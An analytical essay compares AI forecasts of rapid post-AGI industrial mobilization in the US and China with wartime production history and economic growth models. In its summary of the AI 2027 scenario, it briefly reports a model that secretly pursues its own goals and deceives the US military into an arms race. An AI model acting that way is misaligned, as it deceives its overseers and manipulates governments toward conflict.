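# How fast could the United States and China mobilize industry after AGI? Special economic zones, permitting waivers and wartime production

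## What the scenarios assume governments and factories will do

Mobilization is a government-directed shift of an economy's labor, materials and plants to one urgent purpose, usually war. The best-known American case began in 1940, when car makers, shipyards and aircraft companies turned to making weapons. Since 2024, several detailed forecasts about artificial intelligence have described another mobilization. In these forecasts, AI overtakes people at most mental work within a few years. The United States and China each fear that the other will gain a decisive military advantage from it, and both governments direct industry to build robots and weapons at wartime speed or faster. Steps that normally take years, such as environmental review or building a plant, take months.

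How fast a country can mobilize industry depends on how quickly its government can decide to act and clear away its own rules, and on how quickly factories can then deliver. The forecasts give dates and quantities for both, so we can compare them with what governments and factories have done before.

### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do the cognitive work people do, at a competitive cost. Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Neither definition includes physical work, but AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* gives a reason to expect that AGI could do it too. Remote jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation already require spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control, so a system that could do every remote job could also operate a robot if it had one. The forecasts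 therefore depend on factories to build the robots. An "industrial explosion" is rapid growth of physical production in which automated factories build more automated factories.

A special economic zone is an area where a government applies different, usually lighter, rules to attract or speed up investment. A permitting waiver legally allows a project to start without some or all of the approvals it would normally need, such as an environmental review or a building permit. The zones in the AI forecasts include permitting waivers, but a government can also create a zone that offers only tax relief, or waive permits for a single project anywhere in the country.

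### Situational Awareness: mobilizing for computing power

In *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series on the strategic consequences of AGI, Leopold Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". Hundreds of millions of AGIs could then automate AI research, he wrote, and compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less.

In these essays, industrial mobilization starts before AGI and aims to produce computing power. As AI revenue grows, many trillions of dollars go into chips, datacenters and electricity supply before the end of the decade, and US electricity production rises by tens of percent. The essays also call for looser permitting and environmental review so that new power plants can be built in time. The government takes a leading role only later. Aschenbrenner expected the national security agencies to step in as the race with China intensified, and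 forecast "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no startup could handle superintelligence.

This is a fairly modest claim about factories. Tens of percent more electricity over five years would be a large change for the American grid, but it would require much less of industry than building a new robot sector in six months. The claim about government is bolder, because it predicts when the federal government will take over the most valuable technology in the economy, or at least share in running it.

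### AI 2027: a million robots a month

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) continues the story past AGI and gives monthly production figures. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, the research group that published the scenario in April 2025. The story is told mostly month by month and uses invented companies, with OpenBrain as the leading American developer and DeepCent as its Chinese rival. It splits into two endings in October 2027, when a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using a model that seems to be working against its makers. The committee stops and builds safer models in the "slowdown" ending, and keeps using the model in the "race" ending. Special economic zones and mass production of robots follow in both.

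The dates below combine the narrative with the list of milestones in the online edition, AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025).

| Event | Slowdown ending | Race ending |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain announces AGI | July 2027 | July 2027 |
| President uses emergency law to gather computing power | November 2027 | Plan only (August 2027) |
| Superintelligence arrives | April 2028 | December 2027 |
| Special economic zones | Announced February 2028, running by May | In place by mid-2028 |
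| A million robots a month | Projected for mid-2028 | End of 2028 |

In the slowdown ending, the political decision takes one month. In February 2028 OpenBrain's newest model, which is better than top human experts at nearly every cognitive task, gives the president three options: hold back, race, or make a deal with China. The president chooses to race. DeepCent's model makes similar arguments in Beijing, and both countries announce zones for a robot economy "without the usual red tape". The passage does not mention a statute that would authorize the American zones, and nobody in the story challenges them in court.

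The robot production estimate is based on US car output, which is about a million cars a month. Kokotajlo and colleagues reason that a company that bought 10 percent of the car factories and converted them might make 100,000 robots a month, or one for each car no longer built. In the scenario, OpenBrain is worth $10 trillion when it begins buying and converting factories. A fraction of a percent of its shares would pay for them, and the factory owners are keen to cooperate because they expect huge profits. Kokotajlo and colleagues make no matching calculation for China.

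In the scenario, production of all the new kinds of robot is on course to reach a million units a month by the middle of the year, which matches the output of the entire US car industry. The converted tenth of the car plants would supply 100,000 of them, and the scenario does not explain where the other 900,000 come from. The total is easier to reach because the scenario counts humanoids, autonomous vehicles and specialized assembly-line equipment as robots. By May, many of the new robots cannot move around. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe these as closer to machine tools, which cut or shape metal parts and are needed to make other machines.

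Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that the supply of high-precision reducers (gear units used in robot joints) currently limits humanoid production to about 500,000 a year. That limit is about 30 times present output. The scenario's million units a month is 12 million a year, but the scenario doesn't specify how many of those are humanoids, so it is unclear how far the two numbers conflict.

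According to Epoch AI, building a new factory takes six to nine months at the fastest in China, more often ten to twelve, and over two years in most Western countries. Zones announced in February and producing in May would therefore have to rely almost entirely on converting existing civilian plants to make different products.

Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this would be the fastest conversion of assembly lines in history, but call it plausible because superintelligences would direct the work from top to bottom. They base it on the Second World War, when car factories switched to making planes and tanks. In an appendix, they guess that the conversion in the story is "about 5x faster" than the wartime one, and say they are very uncertain. In the slowdown ending, production reaches a million units a month four or five months after the zones are announced, and in the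 race ending it takes about six. Five times those intervals is 20 to 30 months, so the scenario implies that wartime conversion took roughly two years.

### Central planning in the race ending

In the race ending, the motive is military from the start. OpenBrain's superintelligent model, Agent-5, which secretly pursues its own goals, convinces the US military that China is building terrifying new weapons. Chinese AIs convince their government that the United States is doing the same. By mid-2028 both countries have networks of special economic zones in which AI "acts as central planner" and the government waives red tape. Wall Street invests trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs to AI move to the zones for high pay and shares, and Agent-5 tells them through phones and augmented-reality glasses how to build each part of a factory.

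Most of the new capacity goes to building more capacity, while some makes consumer goods and some makes weapons. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that the zones' economy would double in about a year if it had to rely on its own output, and in less time while it can trade with everyone else. By late 2029 robots and factories have overcrowded the first zones, and more zones open around the world.

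The waiver applies only inside the zones. Elsewhere, ordinary regulators still operate, and new medicines pass through the US Food and Drug Administration faster than ever before but still, in the scenario's words, at "excruciatingly slow" speed. Kokotajlo and colleagues assumed that governments would lift regulation in chosen places for military reasons, not that superintelligence would end regulation in general.

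The two endings are not very consistent with each other. Superintelligence arrives four months earlier in the race ending, yet the zones open later there, and production reaches a million a month about half a year after the date projected in the slowdown ending. The story gives no reason for the gap. The monthly figures are probably best read as accurate to within half a year or so, even if one accepts the scenario's assumptions.

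The same AI Futures Project scenario includes an earlier, slower mobilization. In mid-2026 China's leader decides to nationalize AI research and creates a "Centralized Development Zone" at the Tianwan nuclear power plant to house a giant datacenter. By August 2027 almost all of China's AI computing power works for the national effort, and more than half of it sits at Tianwan. Bringing together chips and researchers takes a one-party state over a year, while the factory zones of 2028 complete a harder task in three months. In the scenario, the later effort is faster because AI directs the suppliers and workers by 2028.

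### Emergency powers

The Defense Production Act is a 1950 US law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defense. Both endings of *AI 2027* mention it, but neither applies it to robots. In August 2027, the White House draws up a plan to use the Act to take datacenters from companies trailing OpenBrain and give them to OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent, compared with 10 percent for DeepCent.

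In the slowdown ending, the president carries this out in November. The five trailing companies lose their AGI projects, and OpenBrain buys most of their computing power. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in a note that this goes smoothly because the heads of the companies have already agreed to it. They file no lawsuits and accept token payments in return for positions in the merged organization for themselves and much of their staff. About 20 percent of the world's computing power is in the United States but stays out of reach, because it is scattered over small clusters or tied up in critical uses.

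The scenario uses emergency law only once, against owners who have consented, and the car factories are bought. Neither ending therefore addresses how fast Washington could act against a manufacturer that refused to sell or a supplier that preferred other customers.

### AI 2040: zones that hold growth back

A government can also use a zone to contain what is inside it. Kokotajlo described something close to this in an interview for The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). If the next few years went well, he could imagine most people living much as before, with "special economic zones" full of robots somewhere nearby.

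AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A* and published in July 2026, turns the idea into a policy recommendation, which the group says is not a prediction. In the plan, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, inspect each other's datacenters and delay superintelligence until 2040. AI somewhat short of superintelligence still makes both economies grow extremely fast, and that growth itself becomes a danger.

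In *Plan A*, countries confine AI-assisted growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and wrote some of the text of *Plan A*, gives two reasons in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). If the American and Chinese economies started out equal and grew by 150 and 100 percent a year respectively, the American economy would be nine times larger after ten years, and the United States could crush China. Unmonitored laboratories could also use the technology behind new cancer cures to make biological weapons.

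Under *Plan A*, total production of robots and computing power may grow no more than fourfold a year, according to terms quoted in a LessWrong review, *Plan A by AI 2040*. The United States has a cap of 80 million robots in 2032, and companies need a permit for each one, at a cost of around $200,000. These limits are generous, since 80 million robots would take more than six years to build at the rate in *AI 2027*, a million a month. *Plan A* therefore also assumes that factories can multiply very quickly. The same group wrote both scenarios, so their agreement is not independent support for that assumption.

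The reviewer expects the robot cap to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. A per-person limit would reduce China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to a limit based on each country's existing numbers. The two countries would also disagree about what counts as a robot. The reviewer suggests leaving the cap out of the main agreement and returning to it a year or two later.

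Each government can open the zones in *AI 2027* alone, whereas zones that restrain growth need a treaty and inspectors before they can do anything. *Plan A* is not much of a guide to how quickly Washington would act. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* says the plan has the United States acting optimally, in its own interest and the world's, while China behaves as it would in real life.

### Revised dates

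Kokotajlo's group has moved its dates later since April 2025, according to notes the AI Futures Project added to the online edition. The story's first milestone, set in March 2027, is a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company does, only faster and more cheaply. In July 2025 the group moved its median forecast for this milestone a year and a half later, but still treated 2027 as a serious possibility. According to a November 2025 note, the group considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI at the time of publication, though its members' median forecasts were already somewhat later.

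The newest date is from the AI Futures Project's announcement of *Plan A*, which puts the arrival of superintelligence in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments take no decisive action. The race ending put it in December 2027.

The notes revise when AI arrives but not the intervals that follow, such as the three months between the announcement of the zones and the first production in them. If those intervals still hold, the factory zones move from 2028 to about 2030 or 2031, and governments and factories would have to act just as fast as before.

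### Four claims to test

The forecast of mobilization within months contains four claims, and any one could be wrong even if the others are right. For example, a president might suspend every permit in a week, but machine tools might still take two years to arrive. Or a plant might be ready to convert while a court delays the waiver it needs. Past mobilizations and construction programs offer evidence on all four claims, but none had superhuman planners. AI may be able to shorten delays caused by poor coordination, like those in 1942, more easily than delays caused by the time it takes to pour a foundation or build a press.

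| Claim | In *AI 2027* | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Governments decide within months | Both countries announce zones seven months after OpenBrain announces AGI (slowdown ending) | Time from a shock to a binding decision in past crises |
| Governments can remove legal obstacles at once | Zones start without the usual approvals and are running three months later | How long past waivers took, and what they left in place |
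| Plants convert within months | A tenth of US car factories turn to robots, and total output heads for a million units a month by mid-2028 | Time from order to delivery at a stated rate in past conversions |
| Output then compounds | Most new capacity builds more capacity, and the zones' economy doubles in about a year | Growth models, and the fastest recorded growth of comparable industries |

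## How the speed of mobilization is measured

Claims about how fast a country mobilized usually rely on one of three measures: the time between a decision and the resulting output, the share of national output devoted to war, or the physical capacity of factories. The same mobilization can look fast by one measure and slow by another, and choosing a different starting date can double the measured time.

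### From decision to delivery

The decision-to-output lag is the time between a government's decision to expand production and delivery at a stated rate. The table breaks this lag into stages and also includes recognition, which comes before the decision, and peak output, which usually comes after the stated rate is reached.

| Stage | Complete when |
|---|---|
| Recognition | Leaders accept that present output will fall short |
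| Legal authority | An agency can spend money, place orders or restrict other production |
| Contract | A manufacturer has a firm order and a design to build |
| Construction | A new building is ready, or an old one is empty |
| Tooling | The machines for the new product are in place and working |
| First unit | The customer accepts the first finished item |
| Target rate | Monthly deliveries reach the planned rate |
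| Peak | Monthly deliveries reach their highest level |

Construction and tooling together make up the time-to-build, which money alone cannot eliminate. Stages can overlap or happen out of order. *Arsenal in Transition* (Wanek, 2026), a history of how American car makers converted to war work, describes an agency that took charge of defense production in January 1941 but didn't get the power to allocate materials to private industry until eight months later. Companies had been signing defense contracts since 1940.

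The measured speed of mobilization can depend heavily on the starting date. According to Wanek, American military planners between the wars started their timetable at a declaration of war and did not plan for large-scale mobilization in peacetime. But Hacker (2025) notes in *Arsenal of Democracy* that most of the new munitions plants were already running when the United States entered the war in December 1941, so a count that starts at Pearl Harbor leaves out most of the construction. American aircraft output peaked in March 1944, 27 months after Pearl Harbor, 46 months after Germany attacked France and 54 months after it invaded Poland.

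*AI 2027* has the same ambiguity. In the slowdown ending, robot production is projected to reach a million a month four or five months after the zones are announced, which is 11 or 12 months after OpenBrain announces AGI.

The measured speed also depends on the state of the economy in the starting year. Moore (1944), in *The Rise in Total Output of Industrial Materials*, found that American output of industrial materials rose 35 percent from 1939 to 1942, or about 10 percent a year. Counting from 1938, a slump year, his index rises 61 percent in four years, or nearly 13 percent a year. Much of that extra growth came from putting idle plants back into use. Moore estimated that existing plants could have raised output by at least 23 percent in 1938, but by only about 3 percent in 1939. Materials output also grew about 12 percent a year from 1932 to 1937, without a war, because the country was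 recovering from the Depression.

The end point of the measurement must be chosen just as carefully. A company can deliver its first unit from a half-equipped plant, with skilled workers making by hand what machines will make later, so an early first delivery is weak evidence about production volume. Reaching a target rate of production is more informative, but governments can set targets that industry cannot meet. Wanek reports that President Roosevelt's goals of January 1942 would have cost an estimated $50–55 billion that year, when a government study had put the feasible limit at $40–45 billion.

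Peak output depends on demand as well as capacity. In *The Paradox of Planning*, Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996) show that American copper production peaked in June 1943, aluminum in October 1943 and steel in March 1944. Each then fell because the government cut its orders, although the mills could have made more. Ammunition did not peak until January 1945, partly because American troops entered heavy fighting in Europe late in the war, so the 37 months from Pearl Harbor to that peak are a poor guide to how quickly the country could have built ammunition plants.

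Hacker writes that planners and industrialists between the wars expected mobilization to take 18 months, but that it actually took several years. Such a forecast is hard to check unless the forecasters specify which of these endpoints they mean.

Annual figures can also hide the order of events. Many historians credited the American production surge of 1943 to the Controlled Materials Plan, a system for rationing steel, copper and aluminum, because munitions output was much higher in 1943 than in 1942. Landon-Lane and Rockoff checked this against a monthly index and found that output had already reached 86 percent of its wartime maximum in July 1943, when the plan became compulsory. They argue that the earlier delay may simply have been the time needed to build up production. If so, better planning would have shortened it less than the older histories imply, which matters for forecasts based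 on superhuman planners speeding up mobilization.

### The share of output that goes to war

The war production share is the part of national output used for war. It allows comparison between countries of different sizes and shows how much a society is giving up. American military spending was only 1.0 to 1.5 percent of national output from 1931 to 1938, according to Wanek.

Calculating the share requires prices for tanks and bombers, and wartime prices are unreliable. Many American contracts were "cost-plus", which meant the government paid the manufacturer's costs plus a fee, so an inefficient factory could charge more for the same tank. Prewar prices are little help because weapons changed so much during the war.

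The War Production Board, which oversaw American war industry from 1942, measured output by valuing physical quantities at fixed prices, usually those of August 1943. The economist Simon Kuznets thought a further correction was necessary. He estimated that war industries in the first half of 1943 were only about 75 percent as efficient as comparable civilian industries had been in 1939, because tank factories, unlike tractor factories, had not had years to work out their methods. Valuing weapons by the resources used to make them would therefore overstate output.

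Landon-Lane and Rockoff present several of these series together. The doubling times below are calculated from their figures, which are in billions of dollars at constant prices.

| Series | 1942 | 1943 | Rise | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War Production Board, munitions only | 31.6 | 56.4 | 1.78 times | 14 months |
| Kuznets, corrected for efficiency | 28.7 | 48.2 | 1.68 times | 16 months |
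| Kendrick, national security spending | 51.7 | 80.4 | 1.56 times | 19 months |
| Kuznets, uncorrected | 55.4 | 81.3 | 1.47 times | 22 months |
| War Production Board, munitions plus construction and new plant | 66.1 | 79.8 | 1.21 times | 44 months |

All five rows describe the same country in the same two years. The Board's two series differ most because one includes construction of factories and bases, which was falling while weapons deliveries rose. A broad measure of war output can therefore be very high while factories are still being built and few weapons have been delivered. Kuznets's correction lowers measured output but raises its growth rate, because the factories were least efficient at the beginning.

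Changes in total output also distort the war share. If a country's war output stays at 10 units while its total output falls from 100 to 80, its war share rises from 10 to 12.5 percent. This could happen to a country that loses territory or cuts civilian production faster than it can convert the plants. Rapid growth holds the share down. If weapons are 2 percent of an economy, and their output triples while the whole economy doubles, the share only rises to 3 percent. In an economy growing as fast as the one in *AI 2027*, the share could stay low even during an enormous military buildup.

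### Physical capacity

Counting units avoids the problem of prices, as long as the unit stays the same. American aircraft changed during the war, which makes their output harder to measure. A US Labor Department index based on airframe weight rose higher than the War Production Board's index and fell less afterwards, and Landon-Lane and Rockoff think the shift to heavy bombers may be the reason. A figure of a million robots a month is even harder to interpret, because a fixed machine on an assembly line and a humanoid each count as one.

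*AI 2027* also bases its estimate on a slightly high figure for American car output. According to Fortune (2026), foreign companies made 4.9 million vehicles in the United States in 2024 and Detroit's Big Three made 4.6 million. That is about 800,000 a month, before adding companies outside both groups, such as Tesla. A tenth of the industry would make a little over 80,000 vehicles a month, not the scenario's 100,000.

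Another approach is to count a country's machine tools. A large stock suggests that the country can switch to weapons quickly, but two countries with equal totals could differ in how fast they can produce a particular weapon if they have different mixes of machines. Ristuccia and Tooze (2013), in *Machine tools and mass production in the armaments boom*, compared German and American metalworking from 1929 to 1944 and found that the two countries used similar types of machine in different proportions. In an earlier paper, *The Cutting Edge of Modernity* (2003), they concluded that German investment fell short of the new American commitment to mass production in some key classes of machine.

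Plant utilization is actual output as a share of what a plant could make. The federal government collects it from a sample of about 7,500 plants and publishing sites, and the Defense Department uses the results to judge whether industry could meet demand in an emergency, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Quarterly Survey of Plant Capacity Utilization FAQs*. The survey asks about two kinds of capacity, which the U.S. Census Bureau's *Instructions for the Quarterly Survey of Plant Capacity Utilization* (2015) define:

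- Full production is the most a plant could make with its existing equipment under normal conditions and a realistic work schedule.
- National emergency production is the most it could make and keep making for a year or more, running as close to 168 hours a week as possible.

The gap between the two measures surge capacity, the extra output available without building new plants. The survey also covers how long a plant would need to reach the emergency level, including time to hire and train workers.

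A plant that runs two eight-hour shifts five days a week operates for 80 hours, so running around the clock would roughly double its output. A plant with a single shift could at best quadruple its output. A tenfold increase therefore needs more plants, more machines or a much faster process.

Planners also can't simply add up the plants' answers, because the U.S. Census Bureau tells each plant to assume that labor and materials are fully available to it and its suppliers. That may be reasonable for one factory, but thousands of factories cannot all hire the same machinists. Steel posed a similar problem in the last quarter of 1943, when American agencies requested 27.5 percent more carbon steel than the expected supply, according to Landon-Lane and Rockoff. Some agencies padded their requests, so not all of the excess was real need.

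### Doubling times in *AI 2027*

A doubling time expresses growth over any period in a common unit. If output grows by a factor *R* over a time *T*, the number of doublings is log₂ *R* and the doubling time is *T* / log₂ *R*.

If 100,000 robots a month is the starting rate in the slowdown ending, reaching the projected million is a tenfold rise:

- log₂ 10 = 3.3 doublings
- over four months (17.4 weeks), output doubles every 5.2 weeks
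- over five months (21.7 weeks), output doubles every 6.5 weeks

The weak point in this calculation is the starting rate, because Kokotajlo and colleagues give 100,000 as what the converted plants might make but do not say that production begins there. If it began at 10,000 a month, reaching a million would take 6.6 doublings, or one about every three weeks. Growth from zero has no doubling time, which is why growth looks extremely fast in the first months of any new product.

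American munitions output grew by a factor of 3.7 between 1941 and 1942, the fastest year in the War Production Board's series, doubling about every six months. The robot timetable is four to five times faster, which is close to the fivefold speed-up that Kokotajlo and colleagues guessed.

The race ending gives a much longer doubling time, about a year, for a self-sufficient zone economy. The two numbers are compatible because the five or six weeks refer to monthly output of a product from plants that mostly exist already. Robot output can rise tenfold while the country's stock of factories barely changes, as when a car plant switches to making tanks. This growth ends when no suitable plants are left to convert. At one robot per car, converting the entire American car industry would yield about a million robots a month, which would complete the 3.3 doublings. Another year at the same pace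 would require between 250 million and a billion robots a month.

The one-year figure is the time a capital stock of factories, machines and robots would take to reproduce itself. Kokotajlo and colleagues support it partly with a rough calculation about Tesla's Shanghai factory. The factory makes 750,000 cars a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons, and probably weighs well under a million tons itself. They reason that if a plant can produce its own weight in cars in less than a year, a robotic economy might be able to copy itself that quickly too.

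The comparison counts cars, not the presses and machine tools needed to build another factory. It also omits the weight of the steel mills, mines and parts suppliers that a self-sufficient economy would have to copy. Trade with the ordinary economy speeds up the zones' growth at first, but buying an existing factory expands the zone without adding to the country's industry.

### Putting cases on the same scale

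Historical cases and forecasts can be compared if each comes with the same five facts. *AI 2027* supplies most of them.

| Fact | How to count it | *AI 2027*, slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | The binding decision to expand production | February 2028, when the zones are announced |
| Months to first unit | First accepted delivery | About three at most, since factories are running in May |
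| Months to target rate | First month at the planned rate | Four or five, as a projection |
| Months to peak | Month of highest output | None given; growth continues in October 2028 |
| What existed beforehand | Plants, tools, designs, trained workers and orders at the start date | Car plants, and robot factories that several companies had built by 2027 |

A lag can look short largely because preparation began before the period being measured. Before the war, the US government placed small "educational orders" to teach companies how to make weapons. Winchester estimated that one of these orders let it start full-scale production of the M1 rifle a year earlier, according to Wanek. Measuring from the main wartime contract leaves out that preparation and makes Winchester look a year faster than it was.

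## Economic models of an industrial build-up after AGI

*AI 2027* bases its one-year doubling time partly on the weight of the cars leaving a Tesla factory. Other researchers, using national statistics, also estimate a doubling time of about a year for an economy that no longer needs human workers. Today's economy would first have to be converted into such an economy, however, and in the most detailed model the first doubling comes several years after full automation.

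### Forethought's estimates

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough note from a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a first stage with few robots. AI watches human workers through phones and sensors, tells them what to do and reorganizes the firms they work for. Forethought multiplies three gains:

- The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average one, so good instructions might double output.
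- The best firms are about three times as productive as the average firm.
- Office workers whose jobs AI has taken could move to manual work and double that workforce.

The product is 12, which Forethought rounds to ten. A summary of *The Industrial Explosion* suggests this tenfold rise could come within a few years.

This calculation assumes that output depends only on workers. Making ten times as many goods would also take far more steel, electricity and machine time, and running existing plants around the clock would not be enough. The threefold gain from better management also looks high. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, estimates that a US plant at the 90th percentile gets only about 50 percent more output than the average plant from the same inputs, and that AI could close about a third of the gap between good and bad plants. The threefold figure may be higher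 partly because it measures output per worker rather than per unit of all inputs, but machines and materials would be the inputs in short supply.

In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots. Forethought estimates the initial doubling time of the robot population in two ways, both assuming today's machinery and plentiful AI to run it.

The first model compares the value factories add each year with the value of their physical capital. In 2022, US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so it would take about two years to add as much value as its capital is worth. Forethought expects AI management to cut this time by a factor of two to four, and concludes that the number of robots could double in roughly a year or less. But the $2.6 trillion includes food and medicines as well as machines, and the $5.4 trillion leaves out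 the mines and power plants that supply the factories.

Forethought's second estimate of the doubling time is based on how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night, and twice as productively, might do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. That price includes only a small part of the cost of building the factory, which is normally spread over perhaps ten years of production. If the number of robots doubled every year, the factory would have to recover that cost in one year, and the construction cost per robot would rise tenfold. Forethought therefore lengthens the doubling time to one or two years, then shortens it to about a year because AI would replace expensive engineers and managers.

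Both methods give an estimate of a year only after adjustments that change the result by a factor of two or more, so their agreement is weak evidence. Forethought also expects producing millions of humanoid robots to take years, even after someone has developed a perfect one.

### Growth in a fully automated economy

An input-output table records what each industry buys from every other industry. The entry for aluminum smelting, for example, shows how much electricity, ore and machining go into a dollar's worth of aluminum. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry holds. The economist Wassily Leontief, who developed the method in the 1930s, used it in 1945 to project American steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points, according to AI Frontiers. Military planners then used the method to study how fast industry could remobilize.

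Binder (2026), in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, used the 2017 US tables, which cover about 400 industries. He replaced human labor with robots and data centers, kept all other production methods the same, and calculated how fast the economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made. The condition is that output covers three uses:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

Here *x* lists each industry's output. *Ax* is what industries use up in production, *Dx* replaces worn-out equipment, and *gBx* is the new equipment that lets every industry grow at the rate *g*. The largest *g* that satisfies the equation is called the von Neumann growth rate.

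With a single industry, the equation becomes *g* = (1 − *a* − *d*) / *b*. Suppose each dollar of output uses up 50 cents of materials and 10 cents of replacement parts, and requires 80 cents of equipment. Then *g* is 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5 a year. Because growth compounds continuously, the doubling time is 0.69 / *g*, or about 17 months.

The table gives doubling times calculated from Binder's growth rates. Each row adds a source of delay to the rows above it.

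| Included in the calculation | Plants used as at present | Emergency operation | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of robots and computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years | 0.55 years |
| More expensive mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 years | 0.6 years |
| Construction and delivery lags | 1.5 years | 1.2 years | 0.7 years |
| Consumption of part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

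The measure of emergency operation comes from the Census Bureau's survey of plant capacity and allows for maintenance. Binder expects robot factories to do somewhat better, but not to run every hour of the week.

The cost of robots has little effect on how fast the economy grows. In Binder's calculation, a $30,000 robot pays for itself in six weeks, but the economy still takes around a year to double. Robots are a small part of what has to be copied, since a growing economy also needs more machine shops, steel mills and power plants.

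Energy matters more. In Binder's model, an economy using fossil fuels and emergency operation grows at a rate of 0.79 a year before lags, doubling in about 11 months. An electrified economy using solar panels and four-hour batteries would grow at 0.45, doubling in about 18 months. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder finds that thin, short-lived solar panels could in theory let energy production double within weeks, but that design depends on decades of engineering advances, so it would help little in the first years. A government that wanted to build quickly would therefore have reason to burn gas and coal first.

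### Why the first doubling is slow

To grow as fast as possible, the US economy would have to devote more of its output to goods that make other goods. Machinery is 1.1 percent of output now, but 17 percent in the fastest-growing economy in Binder's model. Construction rises from about 5 to 20 percent, and basic metals from 0.6 to 7 percent.

Binder first estimates the transition with a toy model. Investors set up an autonomous sector that reinvests all its output and also receives a fixed share of GDP each year. If *K* is the sector's capital, *Y* is the output of the ordinary economy and *s* is the share it hands over, then

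d*K*/d*t* = *gK* + *sY*

Starting from nothing, the capital after *t* years is

*K* = (*sY* / *g*)(*e*^(*gt*) − 1)

If a dollar of annual output requires *k* dollars of capital, the autonomous sector matches the old economy when *K* = *kY*. Total output has then doubled, assuming the old economy has stayed the same size. Solving for the time gives

*T* = (1 / *g*) ln(1 + *gk* / *s*)

Binder sets *s* at 13 percent, the share of US GDP that now goes into structures, equipment and housing, and finds that the first doubling takes about five years. If *s* is only 0.1 percent, it takes about twelve. Round values of *g* = 0.6 and *k* = 3 give similar times of 4.5 and 12.5 years.

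Money therefore has a limited effect. Halving the share from 13 percent delays the first doubling by a little over a year. If the share tripled to 39 percent, the first doubling would still take nearly three years with the same round values. Binder regards 13 percent as a rough upper limit because most of the remaining economy makes things an autonomous sector can't use.

Binder's main transition model divides the economy into 71 sectors. A planner chooses how much of each sector's capacity to use and where to invest, aiming for the fastest-growing mix of sectors. Consumption stays at its present level. He uses the output of electricity and other utilities as the best single measure of the economy's size, because everything needs energy. The table shows how many years after full automation utilities reach each multiple of their present output.

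| Utilities output | Free labor | Robots and computing at cost | Same costs, plants running around the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice | 4.1 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Four times | 5.8 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| Eight times | 7.2 | 7.7 | 4.9 |

Machinery and basic metals double within months because they start small and the planner sends resources there first. Utilities grow slowest because they are already a large part of the economy and new power plants take a lot of capital. Later doublings are faster because the machine makers and metal plants have already expanded. If plants run around the clock, the first doubling takes 2.4 years, the second 1.4 and the third 1.1.

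These figures assume that new equipment works as soon as someone pays for it. Binder thinks an average lag of 0.3 to 0.5 years is realistic, which lengthens the first doubling under continuous operation from 2.4 years to about four. With a half-year lag and half of output reinvested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. With a one-year lag and 30 percent reinvested, the first takes 6.7 years. His central range for the first doubling is four to five years.

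Binder also lets the planner tear down existing buildings and equipment and reuse the parts. Even if nearly everything were recoverable, this would speed up the growth of utilities by a few months at most. People are still using most of the country's capital, and much of the rest is housing and other property that is no use for building factories. Postponing purchases of cars and appliances also has a negligible effect, because durable goods are under 2 percent of consumption. These results do not rule out rapidly converting car plants to robot production. Robot manufacturing is only 1.4 percent of the fastest-growing economy in Binder's model, so robot output could jump without much change in the supply of electricity.

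### Robots from car factories

In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd estimated how many humanoid robots the world's car industry could make if it converted. The world produces about 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms. At 80 kilograms per robot, the same weight would make 1.7 billion robots. Todd assumed that conversion would lose half the capacity and rounded the result to a billion robots a year, a rate the industry could perhaps reach in under five years. Without the car plants, a company that started at 10,000 robots a year and doubled its output annually would take 17 years to reach that rate.

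Todd's ratio is about nine robots per car, compared with one per car in *AI 2027*. If Todd is right, a tenth of the US car industry could make about 750,000 robots a month, most of the million in the scenario.

Estimates of factory output per square foot favor the lower ratio. Epoch AI estimated that the American company Agility's RoboFab plant could make about 0.09 humanoids per square foot a year, while car factories make about 0.1 vehicles. At RoboFab's estimated density, all the world's car plants would produce around 80 million humanoids a year. The RoboFab figure is a guess that assumes the plant reaches 60 percent of its target of 10,000 humanoids a year, and it currently makes a few hundred.

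Readers of Todd's estimate raised similar problems on his site and on the forum LessWrong. A humanoid has more motors and joints than a car, so each kilogram needs more machine time. Some car plants would have to keep making cars, though Todd replied that converting half of them would still yield 500 million robots. Todd also relayed a suggestion that making batteries for a billion robots a year would require ten times current lithium production. Another reader argued that parts suppliers, not the final factory, usually limit output, and expected the whole process to take 20 years.

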